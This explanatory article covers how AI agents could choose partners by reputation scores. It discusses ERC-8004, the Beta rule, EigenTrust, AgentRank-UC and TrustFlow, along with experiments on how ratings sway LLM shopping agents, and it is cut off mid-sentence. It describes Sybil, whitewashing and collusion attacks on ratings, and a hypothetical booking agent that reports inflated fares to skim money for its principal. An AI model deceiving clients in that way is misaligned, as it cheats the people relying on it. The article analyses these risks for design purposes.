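# How AI agents could choose partners by reliability ratings, and how such ratings fail

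## Why would AI agents choose partners by rating?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that takes actions such as calling tools, buying services or delegating tasks. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation that controls it. Some of the agents it delegates to belong to strangers, and it can use a reputation system to decide which of them to hire. Such a system combines earlier clients' judgements into a numerical rating and shows it to the next client. Shoppers have used such ratings on online marketplaces for decades. When the client is an AI agent, software reads the rating and acts on it, often without a person seeing it.

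Agents already make purchases. When the Linux Foundation (2026) launched a body to govern a payment protocol for software, Raj Parekh of the Monad Foundation, which belongs to that body, said agents now book travel, restock inventory and buy computing capacity for people and businesses. Parekh's organisation has an interest in that trade, and he gave no figures. The available payment counts, given below, show a great many transactions of very small value.

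### Quality that the client cannot see

Suppose a traveller asks an AI travel agent to arrange a week in Lisbon. The travel agent can plan the trip but cannot make reservations, so it looks for a booking agent to make them. Here the travel agent is the client, and the booking agent is the provider of the service. The client may rate the provider afterwards.

Before a deal, the client knows little about the provider beyond what the provider's principal has chosen to publish. In Agent-to-Agent (A2A), Google's protocol for messages between agents, the principal publishes an AgentCard, a file listing the agent's identity, skills and contact details. Hu and Rong (2025) point out in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, a comparison of how such protocols establish trust, that nobody verifies the card's claims. A provider built on a language model can also overstate its abilities without any intent to deceive,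 because these models sometimes produce confident falsehoods, including about themselves. A digital signature shows that a description belongs to a particular agent, but not that the description is accurate.

Clients discover some defects after the job but may never discover others. Everyone finds out about a missing hotel reservation when the traveller arrives, but if the booking agent reported a fare forty euros above the cheapest one available, the travel agent would discover that only by repeating the search it had paid the booking agent to do. Economists call something an experience good if the buyer learns its quality by using it, and a credence good if its quality stays hidden even after use. Much of what agents sell to each other is at least partly a credence good. A summary of a long contract can omit a clause, and a piece of code can contain a security hole that nobody triggers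 for a year. Hu and Rong warn that false output can also mislead a reputation system when clients cannot easily check the facts.

Pooling ratings helps with experience goods, whose quality buyers can judge only after buying them. A client that hires a booking agent once learns how good the agent is too late to benefit, but the client's rating can help the next one choose. Pooling helps much less with credence goods, whose quality buyers can't easily judge even afterward. If two hundred clients all fail to notice that a booking agent inflated their fares, they will all give it good ratings.

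### Predicting and punishing

A record of past ratings can help the travel agent in two ways. One is prediction, since a provider that has reserved the right room many times will probably do so again. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (2014), a paper on how software agents can update their trust in one another, covers only this use. It treats trust as a forecast that the other agent will deliver a good outcome. Its model is meant to separate good agents from bad ones, and making agents behave well is explicitly not a direct part of that purpose.

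Ratings can also serve as punishment, because a provider with a bad rating loses future jobs. A principal who foresees this loss has a reason to make sure that the provider performs. Hu and Rong therefore call reputation an "implicit stake." A stake is literally money that a provider deposits and forfeits if it is found to have misbehaved. A good record is also valuable, and the provider can lose it in much the same way.

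Helping clients avoid incompetent agents is a different job from deterring dishonest ones, as two booking agents illustrate. The first misreads dates written in the American order and reserves rooms for the wrong week. Its principal gains nothing from the error and may not have noticed it. Threats can't fix the software, but ratings let clients avoid the agent until someone repairs it. The second agent can do the job, but it reports a higher fare than the cheapest one it found and keeps the difference for its principal. Its past behaviour is a poor guide because it can be honest on small bookings and cheat on a large one. If anything restrains it, it is the income its principal would lose if it were caught.

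Prediction and punishment also depend on different conditions. Ratings can predict a provider's behavior only if the provider stays roughly the same, and an operator can replace the language model behind an AI agent overnight. Hu and Rong therefore advise treating a major update as the start of a probationary period. Ratings can punish a provider only if clients consult them, the provider has enough future business to be worth protecting, and it cannot easily discard its identity. A travel company that privately logs the failures of every booking agent it hires will get decent predictions from the log, but the log won't deter agents that don't know about it.

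When an AI agent loses business because of a poor rating, the lost income falls on its principal. The agent's conduct changes only if the principal adjusts it, or if the agent has information about its ratings and responds to it. People who sell under their own names are both principal and agent, so results about them do not settle how an AI agent will react.

### Four booking agents

The travel agent has found four booking agents that charge the same price and describe themselves in nearly the same words. Earlier clients have marked each job as either good or bad.

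| Booking agent | Good ratings | All ratings | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 10 | 90% |
| B | 180 | 200 | 90% |
| C | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| D | 0 | 0 | undefined |

A rating is one client's recorded judgement of one provider. An aggregation rule is the formula that turns many ratings into a reputation score, a single number meant to predict how the provider will behave. (Some scores use records of past transactions instead of opinions.) A selection rule is the procedure the client uses to choose a provider from the scores. The simplest pair of rules is to compute each provider's share of good ratings and hire the provider with the highest share. These rules would choose C for the traveller on the basis of only two clients' ratings. They would also treat A and B as equals, although B's 90 percent is based on twenty times as much evidence, and they cannot rank D.

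The order changes again if the travel agent ranks the providers by how much they have to lose. B's principal might need many months to rebuild a record of 200 jobs, while C's principal could abandon the name and rebuild its record of two out of two within a week.

Such tables can mislead in several standard ways. C's two good ratings might both come from C's own principal. In a Sybil attack, one party creates many identities and uses them to rate or pay itself, or to attack a rival. D might be a new agent, or it might be an old cheat that has used whitewashing, which means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. If D is new and is the best of the four, the travel agent cannot tell. This is a cold start, in which the system has no data about a new provider or client. A client that guards against whitewashing by refusing every provider without a history also shuts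 out honest newcomers, who then never acquire one. The market is in lock-in when clients keep choosing established providers although others are as good or better.

### Other grounds for trust

A client can also rely on things other than ratings. Hu and Rong distinguish six grounds for trust in agent protocols, including reputation and the provider's own description of itself. A third is certification, in which a trusted issuer signs a credential for the provider's identity or competence. This works from the first day, even for D, but the credential may be out of date. A provider can also deposit a stake that it loses for misconduct, in which case the client relies on the threat of loss as a deterrent and on somebody detecting the misconduct. Technical proof can establish that the provider ran exactly the computation it claims, but a bad procedure run faithfully also passes. Finally, the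 client can restrict what the provider can do, for instance by giving it a payment authorisation capped at the price of the room.

Hu and Rong's scheme has no separate category for human curation, but it does appear in their account of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). Google, PayPal and others introduced AP2 so that agents can pay with a user's signed authorisation. In its early phase, AP2 relies on a hand-kept list of approved participants. Hu and Rong note that this makes joining harder and gives power to whoever keeps the list.

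The argument for ratings is that they cover what these alternatives miss. No cryptographic proof can show that a hotel room was quiet or that an itinerary suited a family with small children, and no certifier will examine every booking agent on the internet. Clients form opinions on such matters by using the service. Hu and Rong say reputation can cover areas where formal checks are impractical or judgements are subjective, but they would not rely on it alone for consequential actions.

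### The systems now in operation

The protocols agents use to communicate do not settle whom to trust. A2A lets agents discover each other and exchange tasks, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) observes that both leave trust to whoever builds the application on top. That can work inside a company, where an administrator can list the permitted agents in advance. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) set out to let agents deal with strangers, because A2A at the time operated within organisational boundaries and presupposed trust between the two agents.

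ERC-8004 is their proposed remedy, a standard for shared public records about agents on Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers keep in common and to which anyone can add entries for a fee. The standard went live there on 29 January 2026, and within days on two other chains, BNB Smart Chain and Base. It has three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a permanent number and a link to a file describing its services. The Reputation Registry holds feedback from clients. The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, such as a third party repeating the computation with its own money at stake. Clients were meant to rely on feedback for low-stakes tasks, such as ordering a pizza (the standard's own example), and demand validation for high-stakes ones. However, Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of the Validation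 Registry on the main networks up to mid-May 2026.

A feedback record contains the number of the rated agent, the address of the client's wallet and a numerical value. The client can add two short labels for what the value measures, the service endpoint concerned, a link to a longer file, and a digital fingerprint of that file that reveals later changes. The labels help readers interpret the value, which may be a quality score from 0 to 100, a response time or some other metric, according to QuickNode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026), the documentation of a site that displays these records. A booking agent might have 90 under "quality" and 40 under "cost".

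Anyone with a wallet may write a record, except the rated agent's owner and the operators whom the owner has approved. The registry takes the client's address from the transaction itself, so nobody can sign with somebody else's wallet without its key. Only the client who wrote a record can revoke it, and the original stays visible. The longer file can include a proof of payment, but this is optional. An earlier version of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard expected the provider to sign a permission before a client could rate it, which gave providers some say over who rated them. Under the deployed rule, people who never hired the agent can rate it too. QuickNode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows what may result. The record dates from the day after the launch and gives an agent 80 points, with no labels or mention of a job. Its comment praises the standardisation of agent interactions in general.

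By mid-May 2026, Xiong and colleagues had counted more than 170,000 registered agents and over 150,000 feedback records on the three chains. Most of the agents are placeholders. Only 3 to 15 percent, depending on the chain, had a valid description file with at least one service endpoint. The feedback is also unreliable, since they flagged well over half of the reviewers on every chain as members of coordinated Sybil groups.

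Most of the feedback on registered agents does not yet come from other agents. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) examines the first 10,000 registrations and reports 980 feedback records from 197 addresses. One address submitted 645 of the records. Common labels included "liveness" and "reachability", which concern whether an agent responds at all. A post on an Ethereum research forum, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, reports that ordinary wallets supply most of the feedback and that registered agents rarely interact with each other. Software can also control an ordinary wallet, so this may undercount agents, but the feedback did not yet show the machine-to-machine market that the registry's designers had in mind.

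An ERC-8004 identity is also a token that its owner can transfer, and the feedback stays attached to it. A new owner could therefore take over B's 180 good ratings. A client cannot tell from a name or wallet address alone whether the record belongs to the agent it is about to hire. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should tie together its operator, its software or model version, its permitted tasks and the evidence of its past behaviour, so that clients can check this.

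Payment runs on separate systems. The most prominent is x402, which Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, released in May 2025 and later handed to the Linux Foundation. API Evangelist's *x402* describes the sequence. A program requests something from a server, which returns its terms and the long-neglected web status code 402, "Payment Required". The program sends back a signed payment, and an intermediary called a facilitator verifies and settles it, usually in stablecoins, which are digital tokens pegged to a currency. The buyer needs no account and no prior contact with the seller. OSS Korea's conference slides, *x402 Open Payments. Open Governance* (2026), report 75.41 million transactions worth $24.24 million over thirty days, spread across 22,000 sellers.

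That is about 32 cents per payment. Some of the buyers may not have been AI agents, since other software also uses x402, but such small payments explain much of the appeal of automatic ratings. Nobody will pay a person to vet a provider for a 32-cent job, or go to court if the job goes badly. A score that software can look up in a fraction of a second is one of the few safeguards cheap enough to use.

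For larger jobs, the client can withhold payment until somebody has approved the work. *ERC-8183*, a draft standard for Ethereum (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), specifies how. The client names an evaluator and pays the budget into escrow. Once the provider submits the work, only the evaluator can release the payment or reject the work and return the money. If the deadline passes without a decision, the client gets a refund. The evaluator may be a third party, a program that runs a fixed check, or the client itself. The draft provides no appeal or arbitration.

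For the traveller's booking, this would prevent the crudest fraud, in which a provider takes the money and vanishes. But both sides would have to trust the evaluator, who can approve bad work or reject good work at will. Crapis and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend reputation or staking as protection in high-value jobs. They also recommend recording outcomes in ERC-8004, where a completed job would count in the provider's favour. A client can also attach a program to the job that blocks any provider below a chosen reputation score. The program would block D, however good it was, without any person having decided to exclude D in particular.

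Several people have proposed standard scores for agents as Internet-Drafts, working documents that individuals may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Drafts have no official standing and lapse after six months unless renewed. *SwarmScore V1* (Stone, 2026), a draft due to expire in September 2026, defines a score for SwarmSync.AI, a commercial marketplace for agents. The score runs from 0 to 1,000 and uses transaction outcomes from the last 90 days instead of opinions. Paid jobs contribute up to 600 points, calculated by multiplying 600 by the provider's success rate and by a volume factor that grows with the number of jobs and reaches its maximum of 1 at fifty. Verified browser tasks contribute up to 400 more points in a similar way.

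If each rating in the table stood for one recent paid job, this part of the formula would give A 108 points (0.9 × 0.2 × 600), B 540 and C 24. B would also get quicker access to its money, because Stone's scheme holds a smaller share of the payment in escrow as the score rises, down to a minimum of a quarter. D would get 0 points, the same as a provider that had failed at every job, and the draft puts both in its lowest tier, described as "Unproven, unreliable, or new".

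## How does feedback become a score, and a score a choice?

To pick one of the four booking agents, the travel agent needs an aggregation rule to turn their ratings into scores and a selection rule to turn the scores into a choice. Aggregation rules range from a line of arithmetic to calculations over a whole network of agents. More elaborate rules use more of the available information but depend on more assumptions.

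### Averages and totals

If a good rating counts as 1 and a bad one as 0, the plain average is the share of good ratings. This method put C first. It ignores the number of ratings, so it works best when every provider has a long record. It also treats all ratings as honest, equally current and about the same thing.

Feedback in Ethereum's ERC-8004 registry can fail that last condition. Averaging a 90 for "quality" with a 40 for "cost" gives a meaningless 65, so software has to sort the entries by label first. It also has to set how many votes each client gets. Averaging all the entries together would give hundreds of votes to the address that dominated Liu's early sample. Averaging each client's entries first gives every address one vote per provider, though one person can control many addresses.

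*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) mentions a simpler alternative, used by eBay at the time, which is to add up the ratings. If a good rating adds a point and a bad one subtracts a point, B scores 160, A scores 8 and C scores 2. The total puts the best-documented provider first, but it mixes quality with volume. A booking agent with 300 good and 100 bad ratings would score 200 and overtake B, even though it fails one job in four, compared with one in ten for B.

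### The Beta rule

Jøsang and Ismail propose scoring each provider by (good + 1)/(all + 2), as if every provider started with one imaginary good rating and one imaginary bad one. These count heavily for C, which has only two real ratings, and hardly at all for B, which has 200.

| Booking agent | Share good | Good minus bad | Beta rule | Beta rule starting from 9 good, 1 bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
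| A | 0.900 | 8 | 0.833 | 0.900 |
| B | 0.900 | 160 | 0.896 | 0.900 |
| C | 1.000 | 2 | 0.750 | 0.917 |
| D | undefined | 0 | 0.500 | 0.900 |

The formula comes from assuming that a provider has some fixed chance q of doing a job well, and that before seeing any ratings the client considers every value of q between 0 and 1 equally likely. After g good and b bad ratings, the plausibility of each value of q is proportional to q^g × (1 − q)^b. These plausibilities form a curve called a Beta distribution, whose mean is (g + 1)/(g + b + 2). The curve's width shows how uncertain the estimate is. The standard deviation is 0.02 for B and 0.19 for C, so the client knows B's quality about nine times as precisely.

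B's lead over C depends on the starting assumption. In a market where nine bookings in ten go well, the client might sensibly start every provider with nine imaginary good ratings and one bad one. As the last column of the table shows, A, B and D then tie at exactly 0.9 and C returns to first place, because its two good ratings are the only evidence that any of the four differs from the norm. The original formula's even start assumes that strangers fail half the time, which may suit a registry full of placeholder agents better than a marketplace whose operator has vetted its members.

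Jøsang and Ismail let a client split one rating, for example into half a good one and half a bad one for a hotel that was clean but on the wrong street. They also let a rating's weight grow with the value of the transaction. A €900 booking can then count for more than a 32-cent data request, and a provider can't outweigh one failed holiday booking with a few trivial successes.

The rule combines feedback from several clients by adding up their good and bad ratings. This is valid only if the ratings are independent, so the same experience must not count twice. Jøsang and Ismail also assume that no agent can change its identity, and they rely on some other mechanism to ensure this.

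### Old ratings and unreliable raters

The Beta rule treats q as fixed, but a provider's behaviour may change. Jøsang and Ismail therefore add a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. When a new rating arrives, software multiplies the old totals by this factor and adds the new rating. A factor of 1 keeps every rating at full weight, and a factor of 0 keeps only the latest rating.

If B collected its 180 good ratings first, and its principal then installed a cheaper model and the next 20 jobs all failed, its ordinary Beta score would still be 0.896. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, it would be 0.18. But the factor also discounts old good ratings. At 0.9, even an endless run of good ratings never adds up to more than ten, so no provider can score above 0.917, and excellent providers become hard to tell from good ones.

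Decay can also depend on elapsed time. If ratings have a half-life of one week, a rating from four weeks ago counts for a sixteenth as much as a new one, and a provider that has had no work for months drifts back towards the starting score. SwarmScore, from the draft by Stone, uses a blunter 90-day window, counting each job in full until it drops out.

Clients should also trust some ratings more than others. Jøsang and Ismail discount each rating according to the rater's own reputation. By their formula, a good rating from somebody with three good ratings and no bad ones counts as half a rating. If the rater has three good and three bad, it counts as about 0.29 of a rating, and if the rater has no record, it counts for nothing. Buyers and sellers rate each other in their scheme, so buyers have records too. In ERC-8004, an ordinary wallet can rate agents but has no agent number under which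 anyone could rate it, so the formula would always give its ratings zero weight. The formula also relies on good traders being honest reviewers, but a booking agent that serves its clients well still has a motive to give its competitors bad ratings.

In the mid-2000s, long before software agents ran on language models, researchers developed models that combine a client's own experience with reports from others. *FIRE* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2004) uses four sources: the client's direct dealings with the provider, the roles of the two agents (such as belonging to the same company), reports from witnesses, and references that the provider itself presents. The researchers wanted a model that would work in almost any situation in a system where agents with different owners come and go. A client in such a system will often lack one or more of these sources. The travel agent has never dealt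 with D, but D might still have a reference from an earlier client.

Patel, Teacy and colleagues present TRAVOS in *A Probabilistic Trust Model for Handling Inaccurate Reputation Sources*. It starts from the client's own dealings, draws on third parties when those are too few, and explicitly allows for inaccurate reports. One natural way to do this is to compare what a witness has said about providers with what happened when the client hired them. If a witness praised five booking agents and four of them then lost a travel agent's reservations, the travel agent can give that witness's next recommendation little weight. This comparison doesn't assume that good sellers make honest reviewers, but it requires the client to have hired many of the same providers as the witness, so a client that makes only one purchase in each market can't use it.

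### Trust passed along a network

Weighting raters by their reputation is circular, because each rater's reputation depends on other raters. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) showed how to compute all the scores together. The paper addresses file-sharing networks, where members download files from one another and sometimes receive fakes.

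Each member rates every other member by counting the good downloads it got from that member and subtracting the bad ones. It sets negative ratings to zero and divides each rating by the total, so that its ratings add up to one. Without this division, a dishonest member could give its friends a million points each. A member's overall score is the sum of the ratings it receives, each multiplied by the score of the member who gave it.

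In a network of three agents, X trusts only Y, Y trusts X and Z equally, and Z trusts only X. Each starts with a score of one third and in each round passes its whole score to the agents it trusts. After one round X has 0.50, Y 0.33 and Z 0.17, and after two rounds X has 0.33, Y 0.50 and Z 0.17. The swings shrink until the scores settle at 0.4 for X, 0.4 for Y and 0.2 for Z. Another round then changes nothing, because X receives 0.2 each from Y and Z, Y receives 0.4 from X, and Z receives 0.2 from Y. Y ties with X despite having one supporter to X's two, because X passes its whole score to Y. Mathematicians call such a stable set of values an eigenvector, which gives the method its name. In a simulated network of 1,000 members, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

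EigenTrust scores are relative. If X scores twice as high as Z, X might still complete 99 percent of its jobs or only 60 percent. In a network of a thousand members, even an excellent one may score 0.002, so a fixed pass mark means little. Because EigenTrust sets negative results to zero, X rates a member that has cheated it the same as one it has never met. The method also assumes that members who supply good files give honest opinions of others. A member whom nobody trusts has no score to pass on. This matters little in file sharing, where most members both give and receive files, but a travel agent that only buys would have no influence on the scores of the booking agents it hires.

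The network also needs some members whom its designers trust from the start. Suppose two colluding agents, M and N, trust only each other, and M does one honest job for Z. Z now divides its trust equally between X and M. In every round, some of the honest agents' score flows to M and N and none flows back, so the pair eventually holds all of it. To prevent this, Kamvar and colleagues send a fixed share of everyone's trust to these pre-trusted members. If X is pre-trusted and receives 20 percent of every agent's trust, the scores settle at about 0.36 for X, 0.29 for Y, 0.12 for Z and 0.23 for M and N together.

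Pre-trusted members also receive all the trust of any member who has no opinion of others. They must therefore be chosen carefully, because a single dishonest one would undermine the scores. Kamvar and colleagues suggest picking very few, such as the network's designers, but this gives a small group lasting influence over a system that is supposed to govern itself.

The EigenTrust paper tested its method only in simulation, mostly on networks of around a hundred members. When 40 percent of members colluded and always sent fakes, about 87 percent of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10 percent with it. Much of that 10 percent came from honest members, who were set to send a bad file by mistake 5 percent of the time. In a test with 20 attackers among 73 members, the attackers did the most damage when they sent real files half the time, which made 28 percent of downloads fake.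 *TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) reports that a decentralised reputation service called OpenRank now runs EigenTrust.

### AgentRank-UC

Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose a related method for AI agents called AgentRank-UC. "UC" stands for usage (how often other agents hire a provider) and competence (how well it performs). To supply the data, each client would tell the marketplace every hour or day how many jobs of each type it gave to each provider and how many succeeded, with totals for quality, delay, cost and risk. Providers could confirm the number of jobs but would not report on their own success.

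The marketplace then builds two networks from these reports. In the usage network, each client divides its trust among providers in proportion to the number of recent jobs. In the competence network, the client first multiplies each provider's number of jobs by a factor that rises with the provider's success rate and quality and falls with delay, cost and risk. The success rate comes from the Beta rule with adjustable starting values, and older jobs count for less, with a recommended half-life of one to seven days.

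Scores then pass along each network much as in EigenTrust, which gives every agent a usage score x and a competence score y. Instead of favouring a few pre-trusted members, the standard version sends part of the score to all agents equally, so that nobody ends up with zero. The final score is

score = x^p × y^(1 − p), rescaled so that all scores add up to 1.

The marketplace sets p between 0 (only competence counts) and 1 (only usage counts). It repeats the calculation for each type of task, so an agent that is good at booking hotels need not rank highly for visas. Multiplying the two scores favours agents whose scores are balanced. At p = ½, an agent with 0.09 for usage and 0.01 for competence gets 0.03 before rescaling, while one with 0.05 for both gets 0.05, although both agents' scores average 0.05.

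The competence score still depends partly on popularity, because the formula multiplies the performance factor by the number of jobs. A client that hires B twice as often as an equally good rival therefore gives B twice the competence weight, even though Krishanamachari and Rajesh argue that the shape of their performance factor stops volume alone from dominating.

Each client then chooses a provider at random, with the odds of each one proportional to

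(1 − ρ − γ) × popularity + ρ × the client's own estimate of competence + γ × score + ε.

γ is the weight on the published score, ρ is the weight on the client's own judgement, and ε is a small constant that gives every provider some chance of being chosen. With ρ = 0.3 and γ = 0.5, for example, the remaining weight of 0.2 goes to the provider's baseline popularity. Usage is already part of the score, so popularity affects the choice at least twice.

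Krishanamachari and Rajesh had no real marketplace data of this kind, so they simulated 100 agents that performed three types of task over 40 rounds. They made some agents popular but mediocre and others excellent at one task but little known. In the main comparison, AgentRank-UC picked much better providers than usage alone and slightly worse ones than competence alone. The plain success rate did best, but Krishanamachari and Rajesh regard it as an unrealistic upper limit because the simulation supplied plentiful data and every provider served all clients equally well. In another experiment, they held the data fixed and varied p, and the mixed score always performed between pure usage and pure competence.

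The simulations also included a group of colluding agents that hired each other to appear busy. The group received 14 to 17 percent of the total score under usage alone and 11 or 12 percent under AgentRank-UC, but only 6 or 7 percent under the plain success rate. The colluders could inflate their workload but not their results, so the test favoured any rule based on outcomes. The simulations show that taking competence into account improves a popularity ranking, but they give little reason to prefer that combination to a measure of competence alone.

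In another experiment, Krishanamachari and Rajesh tested decay by lowering a popular agent's success rate by 20 percentage points in round 18. The agent's rank fell soonest when feedback had a half-life of four rounds and latest when the half-life was sixteen, but the longer half-life kept rankings steadier. The best half-life depends on how often providers change, which nobody has yet measured for a market of AI agents.

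### TrustFlow

AgentRank-UC needs an agreed list of task types, but many requests do not fit a single type. For example, a traveller may want a booking agent that can also handle a wheelchair rental and a Portuguese insurance form. Seliuchenko of robutler.ai designed TrustFlow, which replaces the single score with a vector, a list of numbers that together describe how much trust an agent has earned in different subjects.

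With only two subjects, hotels and flights, one booking agent might have the vector (5, 1) and another (2, 4). A request is also a vector. To score an agent, the client multiplies each entry in the request by the matching entry in the agent's vector and adds the results. For a pure hotel request, (1, 0), the first agent scores 5 and the second 2. For a pure flight request, (0, 1), they score 1 and 4. TrustFlow uses 384 numbers instead of two, and none of them corresponds to a named subject. A language model produces them from text and gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, so the client can write its request in ordinary words.

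In TrustFlow, as in EigenTrust, agents pass reputation to the agents they deal with, but TrustFlow filters it by the subject of each interaction. If a booking agent with a strong reputation for hotels hires a translator, little of that reputation reaches the translator, because the job was about translation. Seliuchenko compares several such filters, the strictest of which passes on only the part of the sender's reputation that lies in the direction of the job's subject.

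In the basic version, a job passes reputation to the provider whether or not it went well, and a bad result lowers the provider's reputation only if somebody files a separate complaint. The job's weight depends on how often the two agents deal with each other and whether money changed hands. The calculation starts from the agent's own public content, weighted by signs of engagement and quality, so D could have a weak reputation for hotels before it had booked a room.

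Seliuchenko tested TrustFlow on an artificial set of 50 agents in eight fields, such as medicine, law and coding. The content of 70 dealings between agents was known. For another 612, the program estimated the subject from the two agents' profiles. He ran ten searches and counted how many of the top five agents in each worked in the right field. The amount of data made more difference than the choice of filter. With 70 known dealings, the best filter put agents from the right field in 78 percent of the places (39 of 50). With 156, a different filter reached 88 percent, or 98 percent when an agent's secondary field also counted.

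These figures measure whether TrustFlow finds agents in the right field, not whether those agents are competent. Five incompetent medical agents would count as a perfect answer to a medical request. The same problem affects the attack tests, in which four kinds of manipulation changed the result by at most four percentage points. A malicious finance agent that reached the top five for a finance request would count as a correct answer. The results also include no comparison with a plain text search of the agents' descriptions, so they do not show how much passing on reputation contributed. Seliuchenko acknowledges that 50 agents is a small test and that the current version does not reduce the weight of old dealings over time.

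### From scores to a choice

Clients who see the same scores can still choose differently. The table shows the results of applying four selection rules to the booking agents' Beta scores. The last column gives the chance that the job goes well if those scores are correct.

| Selection rule | A | B | C | D | Chance of a good job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the highest score | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
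| Take any provider above 0.8, at random | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 86% |
| Choose in proportion to score | 28% | 30% | 25% | 17% | 78% |
| Take the highest score nine times in ten, otherwise another provider at random | 3.3% | 90% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 88% |

Choosing the agent with the highest score is best for a single booking, but when every client does it, small differences in score can have large effects. Kamvar and colleagues simulated 20 honest members and had everyone download from the most trusted one available. One member was on course to supply nearly all downloads of the files it had, because each download raised its score and brought it more downloads. Which member this was changed with each run, so it depended on luck rather than quality.

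A threshold spreads the work among all providers that pass, and the client can then choose on price. The optional score check in ERC-8183 works this way. Above the threshold, differences in quality don't affect the choice. To set a threshold, the client also has to know what the score measures. A threshold of 0.8 makes sense for an estimated success rate, but not for an EigenTrust score.

When Kamvar and colleagues' simulated members chose in proportion to score instead, the work spread almost as evenly as under random choice, and the system kept out fake files just as well. This result depends on the scale of the scores. EigenTrust gives bad members scores near zero, so clients rarely choose them. In the booking example, the beta scores are closer together, and proportional choice would send one traveller in six to D. A client can sharpen the differences with a softmax rule, which makes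 the probability of choosing each provider proportional to e^(score/T). Lowering T, the temperature, favours the leaders more. At T = 0.1, B gets 56 percent of the bookings, A 30 percent, C 13 percent and D 1 percent.

A client can also set aside some of its jobs for little-known providers. Kamvar and colleagues reserved a 10 percent chance for members with a score of zero, because newcomers might otherwise never get a first job. Bad members can also get jobs this way, so the researchers chose 10 percent as a compromise, based on experience with their simulations.

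More refined methods send trial jobs to the providers the client knows least about. One method adds a bonus for uncertainty to each score. With a bonus of two standard deviations, the order is C, D, A, B. B comes last because the client already knows almost everything about it. If a cautious client subtracts the same amount instead, the order is B, A, C, D. A company that books thousands of trips a year can recover the cost of a failed trial by finding a better provider, but a traveller who takes one holiday a year cannot. The traveller is better off letting others try D and reading their ratings, but if every client does this, nobody tries D.

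A principal can write any of these rules into its agent's code. It can also let the language model read the scores as text and choose a partner, in which case no formula fixes how much a score counts.

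## How much do ratings sway an AI agent's choice?

Researchers measure how much a score sways a language model by showing the model different scores and recording its choices. In most of these experiments, agents buy consumer goods, such as staplers or toothpaste, from an online shop, and the scores are star ratings.

### Choosing between two products

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents ABxLab, a program that sits between an agent and a website and can change a page before the agent reads it. The researchers sent agents to a mock shop with two product pages already open and asked them to put the better product in the cart. The products came from the same category, their ratings differed by at most ten points out of a hundred, and the more expensive one cost at most 50 percent more. In some trials, one page also included a line of sales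 text, such as "This product is a best seller!" The experiments covered 17 models and more than 80,000 trials.

Fourteen of the 17 models were between 34 and 81 percentage points more likely to choose a product if it had the higher rating. If two products are otherwise equal, an 81-point gap means the agent picks the higher-rated one about nine times in ten. Cherep and colleagues also gave the product pairs to 30 people, who made 50 choices each. Ratings shifted their choices by 5 points, too little to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size.

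The table gives the effects in percentage points for six of the models and for the human group. For the equal-ratings columns, the researchers picked new pairs with matching ratings. For the last column, they also edited the pages to make the prices equal.

| Buyer | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, equal ratings | Sales text | Sales text, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
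| o4 Mini | 81.2 | 12.4 | 55.5 | 8.5 | 38.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 75.1 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | not tested | 9.9 | not tested |

Most models responded far more to price when ratings were equal. When prices were equal too, sales text and viewing order swayed the choice instead. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been almost unaffected by order, but now favoured the product it viewed second by 47 points. Cherep and colleagues infer a rough hierarchy in which agents compare ratings first, then prices, then whatever else is on the page. Some models don't fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 responded less to price when ratings were equal, and GPT-4.1 Nano took the first product it viewed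 nearly every time, whatever the ratings.

A travel agent that followed this hierarchy and saw only percentages could not use ratings to choose between booking agents A and B, because both have 90 percent good ratings. It would choose based on price or a boast in one provider's description.

The size of the rating gap seemed to matter less than its direction. In a separate test, one more point of difference rarely changed the choice significantly, except for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding a sentence about the user had much larger effects on the six models that received one. When the researchers wrote that the user cared little for other customers' opinions, the models relied less on ratings and more on price. Each such sentence worked like a switch, so a principal can easily use one to change what its agent looks at, but not to fine-tune it.

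The agents' strong response to ratings may be reasonable. They knew nothing about the user's tastes, so preferring the higher rating makes sense if ratings carry some information about quality, though for consumer goods they often carry little. The evidence comparing agents with humans is limited, but it agrees with a field experiment that Cherep and colleagues cite, in which an extra half star raised sales at the retailer Wayfair by about 5 percent. A more serious doubt is that the products in each pair were shown with their own ratings. Better-rated products may also have had better names or descriptions, and the agents could have responded to those.

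### What a tenth of a star is worth

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, removed this doubt by changing ratings at random. Their simulated shop, ACES, shows eight products in two rows of four. For each of eight product categories, they generated 500 versions of the page, shuffling the products and changing their prices, ratings, review counts and labels. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each made just under 4,000 usable choices.

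The researchers then fitted a formula that gives every product an attractiveness. For GPT-4.1 it is

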